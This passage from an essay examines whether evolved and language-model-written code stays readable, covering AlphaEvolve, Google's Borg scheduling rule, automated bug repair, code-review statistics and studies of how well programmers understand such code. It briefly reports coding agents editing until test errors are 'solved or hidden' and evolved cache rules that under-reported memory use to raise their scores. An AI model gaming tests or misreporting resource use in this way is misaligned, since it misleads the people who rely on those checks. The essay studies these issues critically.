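James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about an abstract program, but people use physical machines, and logic cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Modern proofs cover more of the layers beneath a program than those of 1988 did, but not all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the open-source libraries hold within a model of a particular kind of processor and of the Linux operating system.

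A programmer had Claude attack lean-zip, and jmason.ie (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory errors. The tests found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which the specification didn't rule out, and the other was in the runtime that every Lean program uses. Fetzer was right that the proof had a boundary, but the tester could also use that boundary to decide where to look for bugs.

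What a proof's model leaves out matters most when evolution can use it, as it did in Thompson's circuit. Two of the circuit's ancestors had the same logic diagram but behaved differently, so an equivalence checker working from the diagrams would have accepted either as a replacement for the other.

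## Evolved code in production

By May 2025, Google had been using an evolved rule for more than a year to help decide which machine in its data centres gets each computing job. Google DeepMind found the rule with AlphaEvolve, a system for model-driven evolution. The rule is only a few lines long, and Google chose it partly because engineers could read it.

### How AlphaEvolve changes a program

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is the fitness function. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The user puts special comments around the parts that may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The evaluator can return several scores for each candidate. The search repeats these steps:

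1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It sends them to a language model with their scores and the user's instructions, and asks for an improvement.
3. The model usually replies with a set of edits, each of which pairs a piece of the existing code with its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and the evaluator scores the new program, often on easy tests first so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
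5. The new program goes into the database, which favours high scores but also preserves variety.

Unlike crossover, the language model reads the programs before changing them. According to Google DeepMind's technical report, AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of suggestions from its models. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved at most 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions.

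Writing the evaluator can take much longer than running the search. The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues spent many months discovering which constraints they had to state before AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions.

### A rule for filling data centres

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, it can't accept another job, and those processors are stranded. The evolved function gives each machine a score, and Borg uses the scores, along with other objectives, to choose one. This is the whole function:

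```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The first two lines of the body calculate how much of the machine's free processing power and free memory the job would take. The two divisions at the end add up to the least when these shares are equal. The shares themselves are smaller on machines with more to spare. The rule therefore prefers machines that have plenty of room, in roughly the proportions that the job needs. Here is how it would rank four machines for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

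| Free on the machine | Share of cores taken | Share of memory taken | Score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 25% | 25% | −2.50 | 6 cores, 24 GB |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 50% | 50% | −3.00 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| 4 cores, 32 GB | 50% | 25% | −3.25 | 2 cores, 24 GB |
| 16 cores, 10 GB | 12.5% | 80% | −7.48 | 14 cores, 2 GB |

The last machine gets by far the worst score, and putting the job there would probably strand most of its 14 remaining cores.

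Even a function this short needs careful reading. "Residual" usually means what is left over, but these variables hold the share that the job would take. The function divides by both shares, so it would fail on a job that asked for no memory or no processing power. Borg may never give it such a job, but someone who has read the code knows to check. Reading the code doesn't explain why these four equally weighted terms work better than other formulas with similar preferences.

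Google scored the candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads from its data centres, starting from the rule it was already using. It then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The new rule did better than the old one, so Google installed it everywhere. Later measurements matched the simulator's results, showing that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg only ranks machines it has already found suitable.

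Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The technical report says that the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities it calls "essential" for such an important system. It gives no figures for this one-sentence comparison. Because the evolved code was better on both counts, the example doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

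### Does the code stay readable?

Language models learn from code that people wrote, so they tend to produce the ordinary structure, descriptive names and comments that evolved program trees lack. But unless the score includes clarity, selection doesn't favor clear code, and the code can become less clear over a long series of edits.

The technical report includes an example in which AlphaEvolve improved a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). After 15 mutations, the program had 13 adjustable settings, up from 2, and added random noise in four places. Almost every addition has a comment, such as "Add noise to the target tensor (robustness)". A programmer can follow each addition but can't tell from reading the code whether the program needs all of them.

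The comments can also mislead someone who reads them without the code. According to one comment, the code below it encourages entries to be whole numbers or multiples of ½. But each entry is a complex number, and the code measures only whichever of its real and imaginary parts is closer to a multiple of ½. An entry of 0.5 + 0.3i therefore counts as perfect on this measure, although 0.3 is not a multiple of ½. A second measure partly makes up for this, and Google rounds the entries before scoring the results, so the flaw can't make an incorrect multiplication method look correct.

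*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on how such programs grow. It analyses 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, but none of AlphaEvolve itself. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On tasks from programming contests, where the starting programs were already long, length and the number of constants changed little. The programs grew far less than those in Langdon's experiment, which reached a million nodes, but these runs lasted only 100 rounds.

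Changing constants was the most common kind of edit, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of some runs and adjusted only their constants with a standard optimiser. In 13 of 15 cases, 24 trials were enough to match or beat the run's final score. A team that cares about readability could therefore try stopping early and tuning a simpler program.

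The best program was typically only six evolutionary steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest tasks. A reviewer could reasonably read every change along the way, which is often easier than reading the final program by itself.

An earlier study, *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025), found that models tend to write more complex code when a search prompts them repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes made the programs perform worse. Both studies measured the code with software but did not test whether programmers could understand the finished programs.

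### From Google to its customers

In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, after a private preview that began in December 2025. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, promises "human-readable, optimized code".

One early customer was FM Logistic, which runs a warehouse in Poland with over 17,700 picking locations. Workers on electric trucks collect cartons, and software decides which orders to combine into a tour. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes how the company gave AlphaEvolve its existing algorithm and an evaluator based on 60 tours. The evaluator measured the average distance travelled per pick and deducted points for overloading a truck, missing an order, assigning a box twice, letting newer orders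 overtake older ones, or taking too long to compute.

The evolved algorithm was 10.4% more efficient than the old one and is now in use. It starts each tour from a dense cluster of items, while the old one started from the location that the most orders shared. It quickly filters out unsuitable orders before calculating exact distances for the rest. If it can't fill a truck efficiently, it returns the orders to the pool for a later tour. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria say that warehouse teams can review and adjust these rules, but they don't say who reviewed the code before it went live or mention testing it on tours that the search hadn't used.

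An engineering director at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, was more explicit about responsibility. He said that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision" (quoted in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

These accounts come from Google and its customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* points out that the announcement includes no independent benchmarks. The claims about clarity are even harder to check than those about speed, because the article on FM Logistic describes the rules without printing the code.

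Some of the praise is for unexpected results. Klarna, a payments company, reported "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". In a May 2026 Google DeepMind update, chief scientist Jeff Dean called an evolved circuit in Google's next AI chips "counterintuitive yet efficient". AlphaEvolve proposes circuits in Verilog, the language chip designers normally use, and Google's designers checked an earlier circuit for correctness. The familiar language makes checking easier, but a designer who can read every line may still not see why an unusual circuit is so efficient.

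### Repairs that people read in the morning

Some organisations used evolved code before language models could write code. A rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik schedules and records its clients' treatment with Janus Manager, a program of about 25,000 lines. The program's small team of developers had been adding features so fast that they often released poorly tested code. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program began searching for fixes to its own bugs in September 2016.

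During the day, Janus Manager records any input that causes an unexpected error. After the last user logs off, it varies that input to find others that cause the same error, and adds them to its tests. It then evolves short lists of edits, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program, and scores each list by how many tests the edited program passes. In the morning, the developers receive a report that recommends the shortest list that makes the program pass every test.

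The new tests check only that the error no longer occurs, so a repair that gave a wrong answer without an error would pass them. Haraldsson and colleagues therefore let the developers decide whether to accept each repair. In six months the system found repairs for 22 bugs. The developers accepted 14 as they were, removed useless edits from four, and made small changes to the other four. No suggestion had more than five edits, so the developers had little to read. The system's makers say it roughly halved the cost of maintenance.

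One error involved a line that expected a time in hours and minutes. The evolved repair replaced it with a similar line that expected hours, minutes and seconds. By itself, the new line would reject any time entered without seconds. This was one of the four repairs that the developers changed, though Haraldsson and colleagues don't say how.

Facebook's SapFix similarly proposed repairs that engineers could accept or reject. *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), a record of a research workshop, lists SapFix and Janus Manager among the systems in use and suggests that it was time to study the developers who worked with such tools.

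### Can people maintain machine-made patches?

Fry, Landau and Weimer had already run one such study with patches from GenProg, *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012). They recruited 157 people: 27 final-year undergraduates, 14 graduate students and 116 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. They excluded anyone who scored well below the average student, which left 102.

Each participant read 23 pieces of C code, all 50 lines long, and answered a question about each. The questions were the kind programmers ask when maintaining code, such as what value a variable has at a certain line, or what must be true for the program to reach that line. The code came from 32 real defects in programs such as PHP. Some pieces still had the defect, and others had a patch written by a person or by GenProg. Some GenProg patches also had comments, generated by another program, that described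 what the patch changed but not why.

The kind of patch made no statistically significant difference to how often people answered correctly, but it did affect how long they took to reach a correct answer. Compared with the original faulty code, they took 20.9% longer with human patches that the projects had kept, and 10.6% less time with GenProg patches that had comments. This difference was only just significant. GenProg patches without comments saved no time. Fry and colleagues didn't add generated comments to the human patches, so the advantage may have come from the comments rather than the patches.

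The participants were poor judges of which code was easy to maintain. Their ratings had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match). They called descriptive variable names helpful more often than any other feature, but such names didn't predict correct answers. A company's claim that its evolved code is readable therefore deserves caution if the company hasn't tested anyone on it. Names may still help, since people had chosen nearly all the names in the study, and a program tree without any might be much harder.

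The study also measured only whether people could tell what the code did. One GenProg patch changed a PHP function that trims unwanted characters from the end of text. The original function shortened the text by one for each unwanted character, while the patched function always shortens it by one. Judging by the printed lines, it would turn "abc" into "ab" even when there was nothing to trim. Fry and colleagues treated the patch as correct because it had passed PHP's tests, which Qi and colleagues later found to be unreliable. With the generated comments, participants answered questions about this patch roughly 6% more accurately than questions about the original code.

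Choosing between patches can be hard even for people who know that some are wrong. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, asked two groups of developers to repair faulty C programs. Both groups knew which line was faulty. One group also received five generated patches that had passed validation, but only one patch was correct. The patches gave that group no advantage, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Its members spent much of their time working out what the variables in the patches did.

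### Score, constraint or human check

People who want readable evolved code can reward readability in the fitness score, limit the code that evolution can produce, or have someone read the result before release.

A program's score can include clarity only as a number, and the available numbers measure it poorly. In *VRPAgent*, Hottung, Berto and colleagues (2025) evolved code for planning delivery routes and penalized each program for its number of lines, a form of parsimony pressure, mainly to reduce the cost of using the language model. A search could partly avoid the penalty by putting more code on each line. AlphaEvolve also allows a language model to grade a program's simplicity, which should catch crowded lines, but a long enough search may find code that the model grades as simpler than a reader would find it.

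*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the program database can use length and complexity to maintain variety among the programs it stores. If the database keeps the best program of each size, a developer can see how much better the longer ones perform and decide whether the improvement is worth the extra reading.

Limiting what evolution can change has worked better. The scheduling rule is easy to follow largely because it only ranks suitable machines by two resources, and because a model wrote it in an ordinary programming language. Hottung and colleagues also restricted evolution to two decisions: which customers to remove from the current routes, and in what order to put them back. Fixed code does the rest and ensures that the routes are valid. A reviewer then has less code to read, and a mistake in that code can do less damage.

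But a human check can reveal what the evolved part is doing, which constraints don't. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for rules that decide what to remove from a computer's cache, a small store of frequently used data. The evaluator scored the rules up to 5.1% better than a simple standard method. When the researchers read all 50 rules, they found that every one under-reported how much memory it used, which accounted for part of the gain. Once people know about such a fault, they can add a constraint to prevent it, for example by having the surrounding program measure the memory itself.

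Readability therefore works best as a constraint, with a human check before release. The score is most useful for keeping programs short enough to check. The developers of Janus Manager could check at most five edits over breakfast, but a program of a thousand lines might take days to review, and reviewers could still miss a fault like the one in the PHP patch. If a team doesn't have that time, it can mark a smaller part of the program for evolution.

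## Code written by language models that people do not read

Programmers get most language-model code by describing what they want to a *coding agent*, a language model that can edit files and run programs, rather than by running an evolutionary search. The code usually has ordinary structure and sensible names, so a competent programmer could follow it, but often nobody reads it because there is too much.

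Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but more lines still take longer to read. A colleague who needed an hour a day to read one engineer's changes in 2024 would now need eight hours. Other organisations are producing more code too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

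Most code that language models write and people do not read is still readable. But if agents write a million lines of clear functions, a programmer can follow any one function but not the whole system in a reasonable time. People can probably still explain why most of the code works, because models mostly reuse methods that people already understand.

### What it shares with evolved code

A programmer who wants to know what a model-written line is for can ask a model, but unless the model has a record of the session that produced the line, it has to infer the answer from the code, as she would. Her original request describes what she wanted, usually in more detail than a fitness function does, but it doesn't cover the many decisions she left to the model.

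A model may also answer the same request differently the next time. Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, concludes that people therefore can't certify a model the way they certified older code generators. If a programmer repeats her request instead of repairing a faulty program, she may get a new program with new faults, as she might from a new evolutionary run. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, thinks that trust must therefore come from the checks around the model.

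Many of those checks are tests. An agent typically runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits its code until the errors stop. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, complains that this loop continues until most errors are "solved or hidden". The tests then act partly as fitness cases rather than held-out tests. The problem is milder than in genetic programming, because an agent usually makes a few attempts, not hundreds of thousands, and works from a description of the task. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both the tests and the code.

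### How much of it people read

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of more than 1,100 professional developers, which Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, conducted for its 2026 report. The developers estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code they committed (saved to a project's history). Only 48% said they always checked AI-generated code before committing it, and 96% did not fully trust it.

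Few careful programmers fully trust even their own code, so it is not very striking that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code. The share who always check it, 48%, is more informative, but checking can mean running code as well as reading it, and the other 52% may check most of the time. Sonar has a commercial interest in the result. It also reports that users of its product were 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code, but this may only mean that careful companies buy such products.

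In the same survey, 38% said that AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* gives this as developers' reason for not checking, but the article's figures don't establish that. The article also reports that 61% thought AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. It cites an earlier survey by another company, Cloudsmith, in which 67% of developers said they reviewed code before deploying it.

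GitHub records show what developers did rather than what they remember doing. Programmers and agents submit changes on GitHub as *pull requests*, which other people can discuss before someone merges them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only by AI, so 84% had no recorded human review.

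The low overall rate of human review seems to have more to do with the projects than with whether agents or people wrote the code. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, their counts imply that a human took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work, however, were instructions to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% of the comments on people's work. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a developer can read a change and merge it without comment.

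Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests over time in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the pull requests from AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's code. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for the change. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

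Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who requested the agent's code counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. It seems right to count her as a reviewer when asking whether anyone has read the code, because she didn't write it. She is a poor source of a second opinion, though, since any mistake in her request will look correct to her.

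Reviewing such code can also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Companies have responded by automating some of the reading. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a team of agents now examines nearly every pull request at the company, and the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The agents once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it themselves.

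Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. A person must still approve each change but can do so after skimming it, and Anthropic says customers have reported that many pull requests get no more than a skim.

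### What reviewers did besides catching bugs

An automated reviewer can replace human reading only if people read code mainly to find bugs. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports that 44% of 873 programmers surveyed at Microsoft ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. It also sorts 570 review comments by subject. Only 78 of them, or 14%, concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. The next largest consisted of questions and answers about what a change did and why.

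Counting comments doesn't measure their value, since one comment that prevents a security hole may matter more than fifty about formatting. It also misses the benefits of review that don't appear in comments. One developer copied his reviews to the whole team so that everyone knew what he was about to change. A manager used reviews to train "backup developers" for parts of the software that only one or two people understood.

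Review was therefore one way for a team to keep what Naur called the theory of a program. An automated reviewer can point out a bug or an unused function, but colleagues learn nothing about the code from a review they don't read. In the Microsoft survey, 82% of programmers said that people who already knew the files gave different feedback, which was typically deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. A team that stops reading its code will probably be worse at reviewing it when it later needs to.

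### How well people understand code a model wrote for them

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well developers understand code they asked a model to help write. These developers may seem not to need to review the code, because they followed the work. The 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a minus in place of a plus, in both methods and in a finished version of the third, and asked the participants, who had not expected this task, to find them.

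| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The times are averages adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants understood the model's code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. A programmer who opens an evolved program, or an agent's code that no colleague has read, is in the same position as the participants in the last row.

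Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in programs written with the model. Ten people admitted checking the model's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

For programs this small, the model saved about ten minutes of programming, and the search for errors took only 30 seconds longer. That delay could be much longer in a large system or after several months. The chat model was also fairly weak by 2026 standards and reliably failed one of the tasks on its first attempt. Five participants thought that their own mistakes had taught them where to look, so a stronger model might leave people understanding less.

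Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied a more typical use of agents. They had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that supplied only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other students, despite starting from better programs.

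Careful review helped somewhat. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who didn't look at edits individually. These groups had only seven and six students, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even so, they scored below the average of the students who had written code. Balepur and colleagues also found that students understood the agent's code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments.

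*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) describes an experiment in which people changed an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They answered 48% of questions about the program correctly with Copilot and 52% without it, but the difference was not significant. They had already worked on the program without Copilot before using it, which may have raised their scores with Copilot. People who actively checked the code understood significantly more than those who just accepted the assistant's answers.

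*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a related experiment by Shen and Tamkin that measured learning. Developers who used AI while learning a new skill scored 17% lower on a later test without AI, and those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

These experiments were small, and several used students or older models, so they don't establish how large the loss is in professional work. They do suggest that the loss depends a good deal on what the programmer does while the model writes. She learns much less from asking for a program and seeing it pass its tests than from checking it, and she may learn less from checking it than from writing some of it.

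### Do people need to read it?

In an essay two years earlier, Osmani had advised programmers to review every line of generated code. He now thinks that line-by-line reading can stop wherever other checks have proved as trustworthy, provided that a person still decides what to release and answers for it. How soon this happens depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. A team can see at once that a web page looks wrong and restore the old version within minutes, but it can't quickly detect or reverse the damage from a program that slowly corrupts medical records.

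These conditions are sensible, but one of Osmani's arguments for relaxing the old rule is weak. He points out that the bugs behind Anthropic's incidents had got past careful human reviewers. That is true of nearly every bug that causes an incident in reviewed code, because the bugs that reviewers catch never reach users. Missed bugs can't show how many others human reading prevented, or whether an automated reviewer would have caught those too.

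Ewerlöf accepts unread code in four kinds of software: programs for personal use, demonstrations that an idea works, throwaway scripts whose results people can check, and software meant to do harm. He thinks someone has to understand the code in most other software, including software for medicine, finance and aviation, and should spend more time on it when a failure could do more damage. This is close in practice to Osmani's position that the amount of reading should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

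They differ more over responsibility. Ewerlöf says, "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." Like Matthias's argument about evolved programs, this claim is too strong, since a person can be responsible for choosing to release unread code. Ewerlöf is more convincing when he says that people need to understand a system to fix it after the AI has failed. An engineer who accepts full responsibility for a payment system's failure may still not know where to start fixing it.

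Alexandru Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, is more concerned about slow decay. Badly structured code can work well at first but cause trouble months or years later, when a small change breaks something in a distant part of the program, or when a new feature requires edits in many places and somebody misses one. Experienced programmers learn to recognise such code early because they have suffered from it. Nedelcu argues that models can't learn this in the same way, because training needs a reward that somebody can measure immediately and there is "no fitness function" for maintainable code.

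The available evidence fits this worry but doesn't settle it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that developers change agents' code less often than people's code, but that these changes more often correct the code than adapt it to new needs. This might mean that agents' code has more faults, or that people give agents different kinds of work.

Nedelcu may also be too pessimistic about the reward. A model developer could have agents make a long series of changes to the same program and score the early versions by how well the later changes go. Agents work fast enough to do years' worth of maintenance in much less time. Like fitness cases, such a test would still miss whatever the invented changes did not cover.

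Geoffrey Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, proposes relying on explanations of code. His example is a Haskell function that he made deliberately obscure, with one-letter names throughout. He suggests asking a language model to explain it in simple terms, with a version in Python. According to the explanation he prints, the function sorts the letters of a word alphabetically by reversing the word and then repeatedly swapping neighbouring letters that are in the wrong order. The explanation is correct, and most people would understand it far sooner than the original code.

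The explanation has two flaws, however. It doesn't mention that the reversal is inactive code, which Huntley may have added on purpose. The function turns "cat" into "act" whether or not it first produces "tac". The Python version also has a variable called `moved` that is true when nothing has moved. The program works, but someone who trusted the name while changing the code could easily introduce a bug.

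Huntley is right that a model can explain obscure code to people who could never have read it. That explanation is enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a program does, but anyone relying on the details needs a way to check it against the code, for example by deleting the reversal and running the function on a few words.

### Will models stop writing readable code?

Osmani, Ewerlöf and Nedelcu are mostly arguing about code that people could read if they chose to. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts that people will lose that choice. Models learned from code that people wrote, so for now their output looks familiar. As training rewards them for results rather than imitation, Shavit expects them to "shed our habits of clarity and structure". Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people could test from the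 outside, but looking inside them would take great effort and might not reveal much. If so, model-written code would be as opaque as the largest evolved programs.

Shavit cites chess and Go as precedents. Programs first imitated human players, then trained by playing against themselves, and eventually made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. But grandmasters can still read those moves, so the comparison is better evidence that code will become hard to explain than that it will become unreadable. The comparison is also limited because both games have an exact score and nobody has to modify a finished game, while people often need to change software after it first works.

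The forecast is most plausible where a score measures only performance. Nedelcu's argument implies a way it could come true, since a reward for passing tests and running fast does not favour clarity. AlphaEvolve's counterintuitive chip circuit may be an early sign. Models are also quickly getting better at raising such scores. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks, and the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. However, these figures measure only speed, and a much faster program can still be easy to read.

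Evidence about ordinary code suggests the opposite. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, judging partly by how easily another engineer could understand and build on it. The company expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year. This is opinion from a company that sells the model, and its staff did not all agree. But these engineers would probably have noticed if optimisation were already making code less clear, and they reported an improvement while the models became much more capable.

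This may continue because customers who review code will prefer models that write it clearly, and developers can try to reward clarity in training. For this reason, Balepur and colleagues recommend training agents to write more readable code. Machine-checked proofs may give developers another reason to favor simple code, since proofs about it are easier to write.

Shavit thinks that comments and readability will no longer be worth the effort because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later. But a model without a record of its earlier work has to read the code again. Models learned to read code from examples written by people, so descriptive names and separate parts probably help them too. If training rewarded agents for maintaining programs over many changes, it might preserve some of this structure even if no person ever read the code.

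The forecast had not come true for ordinary software by late 2026. It may be coming true for some narrow tasks that can be scored exactly, but even there a programmer can often follow the code line by line without knowing why it works so well. Shavit could still be right about later models, because the 2026 models may get their style from the human code they were trained on, and nobody knows how much of that style would remain after far more training on results alone.

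Shavit also expects that AI tools will establish whether such programs are correct and safe. He compares trust in software to a story about farmers who balance a pig exactly against a pile of rocks and then guess what the rocks weigh. The same problem arises with a checking tool if people know only roughly how reliable it is. Proof checkers largely avoid this problem but still depend on a correct specification.

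If programs did become objects for study, earlier work on evolved code suggests that people could learn more from looking inside them than Shavit expects. Lenski and colleagues learned a good deal about their evolved program this way, as Thompson and Layzell did about their circuit, though both the program and the circuit took a lot of work to study despite being very small. But unlike physicists studying nature, people who study software can ask a model to rewrite an obscure program more clearly, and then test, or sometimes prove, that the new version behaves the same way.
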